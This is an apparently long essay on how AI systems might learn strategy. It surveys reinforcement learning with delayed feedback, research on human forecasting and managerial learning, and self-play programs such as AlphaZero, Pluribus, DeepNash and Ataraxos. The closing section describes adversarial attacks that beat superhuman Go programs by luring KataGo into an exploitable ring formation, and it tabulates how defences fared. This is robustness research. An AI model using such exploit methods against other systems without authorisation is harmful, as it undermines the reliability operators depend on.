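Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from test results for OpenAI's reasoning models that developers typically need 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much when a model answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this estimate rests on little data, that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since those models, and that training can enable a model to do tasks that no amount of extra computing power would have let it do before. METR's time horizons have kept doubling, which favours Epoch AI's view, at least for work that ends in a clear score.

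### Ways to get feedback sooner

Developers can give partial scores for reaching milestones. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) does this for a text-based household game, so an agent that reaches two milestones before failing still gets credit for them. This requires someone to know which milestones lead to success. The accounting firm could count new customers by June, but a ruinous price cut would also score well. Adding up the scores for separate steps can also mislead. In Emadi's example, each step of a 100-step process is correct 99% of the time. The process averages 99 correct steps, but all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time.

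A second remedy is a value function, which estimates how well an episode will end from a given state. Training can compare the estimates before and after a decision instead of waiting for the end:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V is the value function, rₜ is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose V is 0.30, meaning an estimated 30% chance that the firm survives, and rises to 0.36 after the directors persuade an association of accountants to recommend its software. With no immediate reward and γ = 1, the decision receives a credit of 0.06 within days.

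In temporal-difference learning, the same quantity also corrects the value function by moving V(sₜ) a small step in the direction of δₜ. States near the end of an episode get their values from real outcomes, and earlier states get theirs from the states that follow them, so credit gradually spreads backward. Once V is accurate, an agent can also use it to look ahead before acting. But V becomes accurate only after many finished episodes, and it stays accurate only while the world keeps working the same way.

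Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how accurately learned value functions rank the actions available at a single decision. They returned to the same point in an episode, tried different actions, and ran the episode to the end several times after each one to estimate which was best. They then compared the value function's rankings with these estimates. For the decisions furthest from the outcome, its rankings were close to chance. The tasks were a household game and a simulated online shop, which according to Zhang usually take only 5 to 20 turns. Ranking decisions in a three-year strategy would be far harder. Adding a direct prediction of eventual success, and relying on it only as far as it was accurate, raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

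Their test depended on going back to an earlier point, which developers can also do in training. Barak and Edelman give this as one reason for the success of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. It could test a move, then return to the same position and test another. Simulated companies also allow this, and the business test SMB Bench uses it, but nobody can return a real market to an earlier state.

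Zhang shows that restoring the exact state gives an unbiased estimate of a decision's effect, provided that everything after the decision follows the same rules, while records of past decisions alone may not even reveal whether the decision helped or hurt. Suppose firms cut prices when their rivals are secretly weak, hold prices when their rivals are strong, and prosper in both cases. The records would look the same whether cutting always works and holding fails against weak rivals, or holding always works and cutting fails against strong rivals.

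Qu and colleagues gave a model a different kind of head start, the first part of a known solution to each hard problem. This let the model sometimes reach the answer and learn from its success. It then became better at solving the problems without help. Across two sets of competition problems, its highest success rate on a single attempt rose from 48% to 58%. This method works only if someone already has a correct solution to each hard problem used in training.

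Another approach is a curriculum, in which the tasks gradually get longer. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined simple school mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They scored only the final answer. Training a small model on single problems, then chains of two, and so on up to five, raised its success on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on the longest chains instead lowered it to 1.5%, and mixing all the lengths from the start lowered it to zero. Qu and colleagues also found that mixing in easier problems did not help. The model improved on the easy ones but stalled on the rest.

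Motwani and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the number of attempts needed for each update grows exponentially with task length if training starts on full-length tasks. With a curriculum that starts on short tasks, it grows only in proportion to length. The proof assumes that the short tasks are parts of the long one and that the model doesn't forget how to do them. Mathematics problems fit this well because their parts have correct answers, whereas the first three months of entering a market are part of a three-year strategy but don't end with a correct answer.

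Finally, a person or a language model can score a plan before any result arrives, and could mark the accounting firm's plan in minutes. This removes the delay, but the score is an opinion. Zhang notes that a model that judges its own steps may overrate them. Some developers give the judge information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer to a training exercise, but no such answer exists for a new market. Others have the judge review the decisions after the outcome, although Zhang warns that knowing how an episode ended is not enough to separate luck from good decisions.

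### Can long tasks teach judgment indirectly?

Some people expect judgment to develop as a by-product of training on very long tasks. An AI system that learned to prove theorems requiring months of work would have to learn which intermediate results are worth proving, even if nobody scored that choice. Critics consider this argument circular, because a system without that judgment would almost never finish such a proof and would therefore have almost no successes to learn from.

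Some evidence suggests that models can learn more than the final step from final scores. In one study that Zhang describes, language models trained by reinforcement learning improved first at routine calculation and later at high-level planning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how models that judge other models' reasoning can learn about steps from outcomes. If a model can predict the outcome accurately only by tracking which steps are valid, rewarding accurate predictions also favours tracking the steps. The effect weakens if the model can guess the outcome from a shortcut, or if the steps only loosely determine the outcome. The steps of a proof determine whether it is correct, however long it takes to write, but a company with a good strategy can still fail because of a recession.

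Theory also supports the critics. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) considers models that almost never give good answers at the start. It proves that, in the worst case, training them requires either roughly as many scores as there are possible answers or an amount of computing that grows, within limits, as good answers become rarer.

But a model does not need much initial success on the whole task. *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers a task with 20 steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model would complete the task about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to find by sampling. Training might still make it reliable, since it can already do each step. One participant objected that if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, progress will hit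 a ceiling, even if that ceiling is very high for long tasks.

The experiment with chained problems bears on this objection. Motwani and colleagues gave the original model and the trained one 128 attempts at each chain of six, seven or eight problems, all longer than the chains used in training. The trained model solved considerably more chains, which they took as a sign of new abilities. The result shows that, in mathematics, a curriculum can help a model learn to solve long problems that it would at first almost always fail. It doesn't rule out that the original model had the same abilities but used them less than once in 128 attempts.

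*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from final outcomes need not be exponentially harder than learning from a score for every step. The number of episodes in its guarantee grows with the cube of the episode's length, so a task ten times as long may need a thousand times as many. This result is compatible with Emadi's because the two make different assumptions about coverage, which means how often the training data include the situations and actions that a good strategy would lead to. Jia and colleagues assume that coverage stays good as tasks get longer, while Emadi assumes that it gets exponentially worse. Emadi's assumption is often the more realistic one in a contest with other agents, because a new strategy provokes responses that the old records don't contain. For example, if no one in the accounting firm's market has ever cut prices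 by 30%, the firm has no record of how its rivals react to such a cut.

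## How do people learn strategy when feedback is poor?

A company director may take part in only three or four market entries in a career and wait years for the result of each. Some directors and generals nevertheless have a reputation for good strategy. Psychologists have studied when this kind of experience produces skill rather than just confidence.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth divided learning environments into kind and wicked ones. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and people can tell which action or judgment it refers to. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing, late or misleading, so people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth's best-known example is a doctor in an early 20th-century New York hospital who was famous for detecting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients'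 tongues and predicted who would get the disease. He was always right, because he did not wash his hands and was spreading typhoid from patient to patient. Each correct prediction gave him more reason to trust his method.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains such errors as a mismatch between the setting where people learn something and the setting where they use it. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the new employees also get excellent mentors, their good work will seem to confirm the test even if the mentors caused it. If the local university then lowers its admission standards, the next applicants will differ from the ones the manager learned from. More experience reduces errors due to chance, but it may not help with errors caused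 by a mismatch.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Gary Klein admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues about what will happen and the person has had a proper chance to learn those cues.

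Fire commanders meet both conditions. Klein had expected them to compare two plans, but they usually thought of only one, imagined how it would go, and changed it if they saw a problem. They could do this because burning buildings behave in fairly regular ways and they had seen many of them. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, a regular environment, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still involve chance, though. Poker players often lose good bets, but they play enough hands to learn which bets are good.

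People can't tell from their own confidence whether they meet the conditions for reliable judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

Skill can also be very uneven within one job. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who judge unpaid invoices well but may be much worse at noticing fraud. A company director may have hired fifty salespeople and seen within months how each one performed, but entered a new market only twice. The director's intuition about salespeople then deserves more trust than their intuition about markets.

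### How well do experts predict politics?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest early test of experts' strategic judgment, on questions about politics and economics. The project lasted almost 20 years, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. In total, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

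The political experts Philip Tetlock studied were overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events they considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. They also had trouble forecasting better than specialists from other fields, or than a simple rule that assumed past rates would continue. The better forecasters were "foxes", who combined ideas from many sources, rather than "hedgehogs", who explained most events by one big idea.

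Tetlock has disputed the popular claim that the study showed experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts also had little reason to do their best, since he had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community began a competition in which five university teams competed to forecast world events most accurately. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which included 199 questions, open for an average of 102 days. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year, they put the best 2% of forecasters, whom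 they called superforecasters, in elite teams.

They scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

Σₖ (fₖ − xₖ)²,

where fₖ is the probability given to outcome k, and xₖ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. For a yes-or-no question, zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The second-year scores depended on when in a question's life people made their forecasts:

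| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Their accuracy did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as it should have if their first-year results had been only luck. But part of their lead may have come from working with one another. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10%, and that better formulas for combining many people's forecasts added another 35%.

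The effect of keeping score is harder to isolate, because everyone could see their own results. Scoring was still necessary to find the superforecasters. It also made the environment much easier to learn in than a general's or a chief executive's, since each question had a definite answer within months. The forecasters also didn't have to act on their predictions, and no rival responded to them.

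### Can anyone see further ahead?

Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's first study as a sign that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They argued that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, though nobody could say how. But most of Tetlock's questions were about events no more than five years away, so his results could not show whether long-term forecasting is possible.

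Tetlock had also asked a few people about the more distant future, and by 2022 he could check their answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. Their average error was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage in predicting border changes (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy on those questions fell 2.5 times faster than on proliferation questions as forecasts looked further ahead.

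Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were very small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. All the nuclear events came from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that long-range forecasting always fails. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves visible signs, whereas a border can move after a sudden war.

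Accuracy on short-range questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on longer-range ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat a rule that extended the current trend. They also did badly where change was fast. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

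People with accurate short-range forecasts did not tend toward any particular view of the risks by 2100, so a good short-range record gives little help in choosing between experts who disagree about the rest of the century. This doesn't show that the accurate forecasters' long-range views are poor, since nobody can score those yet.

### How delays hide the effects of a decision

Unlike forecasters, managers help cause the events they watch, so they can easily mistake the results of their own decisions for changes in the world. The beer distribution game, which business schools have used for decades, shows how this happens. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. They pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar for each case they owe a customer.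 Orders take several weeks to arrive.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included students and senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the end. This single change caused stocks to fall, and players ordered more and more until the brewery's orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average. Then the beer arrived, warehouses filled up and orders collapsed. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

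Sterman found that a formula of this kind described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + α (target − stock − β × beer on the way)

Here α is how strongly a player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the average player's was 0.34, so most players kept reordering beer that was already on its way. Sterman compares them to a diner who is still hungry and orders another meal each time the waiter walks past.

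Most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves. A player who believes that customers are unpredictable will try to forecast demand better, which doesn't correct the player's own mistakes. The swings occurred even when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all players how demand would vary.

The accounting firm could make the same mistake with its sales staff. If new staff need nine months to become productive, and the directors hire more every month because sales are still low, the firm will end up with far too many. The directors may then conclude that demand has fallen.

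### Learning only from survivors

People can avoid some mistakes by studying other companies, but those companies are seldom a fair sample. Jerker Denrell, who researches how organisations learn, has pointed out that journalists look for the causes of success in successful businesses and leave out the failures. Suppose 100 firms borrow heavily to expand, and 20 become very large while 80 go bankrupt. Another 100 firms grow cautiously, and 90 survive at an ordinary size. A writer who studies the 20 largest firms will find that all of them borrowed heavily, and may recommend heavy borrowing even though it bankrupted 80 of the 100 firms that tried it.

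Managers also create gaps in their own evidence. Denrell and James March described a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once went badly for them. Suppose a sales method works 60% of the time and every manager drops it after one failure. Forty per cent will drop it after the first attempt and never learn that it usually works. Managers whose first attempt succeeds will keep using it and soon discover that it sometimes fails. Experience therefore corrects overly favourable opinions more often than overly harsh ones.

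Even complete records may not separate skill from luck. Researchers have tried to measure how much of the variation in companies' profits depends on who the chief executive is. But some of this "CEO effect" would appear even if all chief executives were equally good. If yearly profits vary purely by chance with variance σ², and each chief executive serves for m years, then the averages for different executives have variance

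σ² / m.

With five-year terms, chance alone would make executives appear to explain about a fifth of the variation.

In 2014, Markus Fitza argued that chance could account for most of the effect on company performance that earlier studies had attributed to CEOs. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017, using a different statistical model, that the CEO effect was much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered that it was still mostly chance. Researchers can't run the same company again under another chief executive, so they rely on assumptions about how profits vary. A real CEO effect would include more than strategy, since some executives may just be better at cutting costs.

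### What people use instead of repeated trials

A person who can't repeat a decision hundreds of times can look for similar decisions in history. The Good Judgment Project's training taught people to begin with a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past events. For example, to predict whether a president will lose office this year, a forecaster would first count how often presidents in similar positions have lost it. The training also covered other methods, so the 10% gain can't all be due to history. But older research also suggests that history helps. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review by Paul Meehl of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas beat human judges almost every time, even though the judges had more information.

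Case studies contain details that statistics leave out, such as why a rival chose not to respond to a price cut. They also let students practise making a decision before learning the outcome. Their weakness is how the cases are chosen. Kahneman and Klein note that business books often celebrate leaders who trusted their instincts, many of whom succeeded more through luck than genius. To correct for this, a course would have to include firms that followed the same strategy and failed, but fewer people write about those firms.

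Apprenticeship can pass on knowledge that experts can't easily explain. Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and gradually identified the signs they used. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, the researchers made a training course so that new nurses could learn the signs without years of practice.

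Blood tests eventually showed which babies had been ill, so everyone could find out whether the nurses were right. Finding the right teacher is harder for someone who wants to learn strategy. In many fields, researchers identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their past success. If success depends heavily on luck, an apprentice may spend years copying a lucky person's habits.

Theory can replace some experience. A beer-game player who understands delays doesn't have to lose money to learn to account for beer that has been ordered but not yet delivered. Even a rough rule can help if people apply it consistently. When Sterman replaced the players with formulas fitted to the players' decisions, costs fell by about 5%, because orders no longer changed erratically from week to week. But people can become too attached to a theory. In Tetlock's first study, experts with a strong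 need for definite answers were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts and resist admitting mistakes.

People also practise on smaller or simulated problems, as officers do in wargames. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched a simulation produce one outcome after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong. However, these were problems of pure chance, and nothing the participants did changed the results.

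Mark Paich and John Sterman tested whether practice helps on a task closer to strategy (*Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, 1992). In their experiments, 122 students, most with business experience, launched a product in a simulated market. They chose its price and their production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years, against one computer-controlled competitor. New factories took about a year to build. Sales grew quickly as customers told their friends, then fell once most people who wanted the product had bought it. Each student played five times, with a different market each time.

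The students' profits rose from 13% of what a very simple rule earned in the first game to 63% in the fifth. The rule aimed for half the market, assumed that current growth would continue, and added a fixed margin to costs. It beat the students in 87% of all games. Practice didn't make them better at handling the hardest markets, where word of mouth was strong and customers rarely bought again. They had learned roughly how large sales would become without learning why sales would then collapse.

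The students got full and accurate results after every decision, and made nearly 200 sets of decisions in all. Fast feedback was therefore not enough to teach them how the market worked. If the accounting firm's directors practised in a similar simulator, they might learn only what to expect from it.

### Are great strategists skilled or lucky?

One reading of this evidence is that famous strategists are mostly lucky and that there is little skill to learn. When enough people make bold decisions, some will build impressive records by chance. If 10,000 executives each made five important decisions, each with a 50% chance of success, about 310 would succeed in all five. Kahneman and Klein's conditions also suggest that few people could learn to do much better than chance, because major strategic decisions are rare and their results are irregular.

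The other reading is that people learn real skill from a small number of cases. Superforecasters outperformed other forecasters for a second year, and nuclear specialists seem to have been able to forecast some way ahead. People also learn much more from a case than whether it succeeded. If the accounting firm's price cut fails, its directors can find out which customers left, what rivals offered them and when the money began to run short. A pass-or-fail score would leave out all of this. But these details help only people who interpret them correctly. Players in the beer game could see the other companies' stocks on the board and still blamed the customers.

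Both readings can be partly true. Suppose that one executive in ten is skilled and makes the right decision 70% of the time, while the rest are right 50% of the time. After ten decisions, about 38% of the skilled executives and 5% of the others will have been right at least eight times. Because there are nine times as many of the others, they will make up more than half of the executives with such records. Companies that chose their leaders by results would often promote the wrong people, which may be one reason Swedish chief executives did not have the very highest test scores.

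The evidence that people have strategic skill is strongest for parts of strategy where answers can be checked, such as forecasting, and much weaker for whole strategies. If people do learn to plan whole strategies from a few cases, an AI system might learn similarly from detailed accounts of what happened and why, and would need fewer scored attempts than it would with reinforcement learning on final outcomes. If people mostly don't learn this, an AI system has few good human examples to imitate, but its human opponents are not very good strategists either.

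## How does self-play produce strategic feedback?

Self-play lets a program learn from millions of games against copies of itself in a week, while a company director learns from a handful of market entries. It has produced AI systems that beat the best human players at several strategy games, most of which are two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Why zero-sum games are good teachers

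These games avoid most of the problems that make real strategies hard to score. The rules define exactly who has won, and a computer can play thousands of games at once, starting a new one whenever one ends.

Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right level. In chess, Elo ratings measure strength. If draws count as half a win, the share of games that player A should win against player B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

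where A and B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of games, and a lead of 1,200 points means winning 99.9%. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that a much weaker opponent teaches a program almost nothing, because a small improvement barely changes the results. Against a copy of itself, a program wins about half the time, which is when a win-or-lose score contains the most information. The copy improves whenever the program does, so self-play works as a curriculum that nobody has to design.

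But progress is steady only if a version that beats the previous one also beats the versions before that, and in some games it doesn't.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose a program begins by always playing rock. The best response is paper, so the next version always plays paper. The version after that plays scissors, and the next one plays rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but after three rounds of training the program is back where it started.

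In 1951, the mathematician George Brown proposed a rule that avoids this problem, now known as fictitious play. The program responds to the whole record of past moves instead of only the latest one. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the record contains R rocks, P papers and S scissors, the total scores against it are:

- rock: S − P
- paper: R − S
- scissors: P − R

The program starts with one rock, so it plays paper next. Against one rock and one paper, rock scores −1, paper 1 and scissors 0, so it plays paper again. Now paper and scissors both score 1. If the program switches whenever there is a tie, it plays scissors, and the record develops like this:

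| Moves in the record | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/6 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1/12 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 1/300 |

The moves still cycle in runs of three papers, three scissors and three rocks, but each move's share of the record approaches one third. The last column shows the average score against a player who draws moves at random from the record, for an opponent who knows the record and picks the best reply to it. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies.

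A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. A player who does this wins as often as they lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, as long as the players take turns having any built-in advantage, such as the first move in chess. A program can therefore prepare for human opponents without playing against them.

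An equilibrium strategy can also be too cautious. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the pattern would win every game. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tried to overcome this by training a poker program against deliberately flawed players as well as earlier versions of itself.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Chess and Go have fewer cycles among strong players than rock-paper-scissors does, so a program can improve by playing its latest version. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did this at the AI company DeepMind with AlphaZero, which started with only the rules. Its training repeats five steps:

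1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability pₐ for each move a. It also produces a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the final result.
2. The program searches ahead from the position, guided by these numbers. The moves it explores most get higher probabilities, πₐ.
3. It picks a move using the new probabilities, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
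4. The rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term corrects the value estimate. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the term equals (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate for similar positions. The second term moves the network's move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. If the network gave a knight move a 10% chance and the search raised this to 40%, training increases the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the parameters small, and c sets the strength of this effect.

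Each move therefore gets feedback from both the search, which evaluates the move before the program plays it, and the final result, which may come a hundred moves later. At first the search is nearly useless because the network's values are random, but it improves as finished games correct those values.

AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times for each game it learned, using 4,096 positions per update. It used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and only 64 to train the network on them, so most of the hardware went into producing feedback. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program that was both general and strong. Only the method was general, though,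 because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

### Games with hidden information

A chess position has a value that doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the same player would have done with other cards. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one third of such bets are bluffs, paying earns

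(1/3 × $200) − (2/3 × $100) = 0

on average. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold, and if the player bluffs more often, the opponent should always pay. So a program can't work out the value of one bluff without knowing how often it bluffs in general.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player Texas hold'em. Pluribus computed a basic strategy by playing against itself, without human examples, and refined it during games by looking a few moves ahead. Carnegie Mellon University reported that it beat 13 professionals, playing five at a time, over 10,000 hands. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, or $4.80 if the big blind is $100. According to Fortune (2019), training Pluribus would have cost less than $150 in rented computing.

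Six-player poker is still zero-sum, but an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player against losses, because two opponents can change their play in ways that together hurt a third player. Pluribus's success shows that self-play can work without that guarantee. It is weaker evidence about contests in which people form alliances, because poker's rules forbid cooperation.

Long games with many possible strategies created another difficulty. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a program in simple self-play can adapt too closely to one opponent and lose its ability to beat earlier ones. Playing against all the earlier versions, as in fictitious play, prevents this but wastes time on very weak opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained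 against a league of past and present agents and faced difficult opponents more often. For example, if the league weights each opponent by the square of its chance of winning, an opponent that wins 60% of the time is chosen 144 times as often as one that wins 5%. Some agents in the league were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so it did not learn its strategies from the rules alone.

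In 2022, DeepMind used self-play to train a program called DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights another piece. According to *Stratego Master*, DeepNash earned an extra reward for staying close to a reference strategy. Once its play had settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference, and the process repeated. In rock-paper-scissors, this reward would stop the program from jumping from all rock to all paper, and its strategy would move gradually toward playing each move a third of the time.

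DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on a Stratego website. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left the site, and those who remained did not know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

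### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos. In a three-week match, it beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Like DeepNash, Ataraxos learned by self-play with a pull toward a reference strategy, which for Ataraxos was nearly random play. The researchers started with a strong pull and large training updates, then reduced both over time. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast but then stopped learning, and its play often became predictable enough to exploit.

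A second neural network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The records of self-play games include every piece's true type, so the network could learn from correct answers. It took what one player had seen and predicted the types of the hidden pieces one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. During a match, Ataraxos used this network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces, tried out possible moves against them, and shifted its play toward the moves with the best average results.

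Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes an October report in Ars Technica, calls this second network the program's key advantage. Tests by Sokota and colleagues suggest that it helped less than self-play did. Without search, Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2,095 on their scale. Searching with crude guesses about the hidden pieces raised the rating to 2,148, and searching with the trained network raised it to 2,218. The 70-point difference between the two kinds of search corresponds to winning about 60% of games instead of half. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the program beat three of the four top-ranked players even without search.

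Ataraxos played 163 million games in a week of training. Two people playing half-hour games without a break would need about 9,300 years to play that many. Training both networks cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, which played about 30 times as many games as Ataraxos, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. So the drop in cost came from learning more from each game as well as from faster computing.

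These results show that a long delay before the outcome, measured in decisions, is not enough to prevent a program from learning strategy, even when a great deal of information is hidden. The average training game lasted nearly 1,300 steps. The part of Ataraxos that chose the starting arrangement, before any of those steps, learned only from who eventually won. For moves during the game, Ataraxos used value estimates to give earlier feedback, and it trained only on moves that seemed to make a large difference. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and also improved the final result. It helped that the games took place in a fast simulator.

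Training programs for other games no longer requires a large budget either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The program learned through plain self-play, with a score only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

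### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A program can beat every human expert and still have a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play much like AlphaZero. The attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and could check what the copy would do in any position. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

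The attacker was weak enough at Go for amateurs to beat it, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo failed to protect the ring until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help, and it also worked on other superhuman programs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

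KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, and it soon defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against them. "Search steps" in the table are roughly the number of positions the defending program examined before each move.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
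|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

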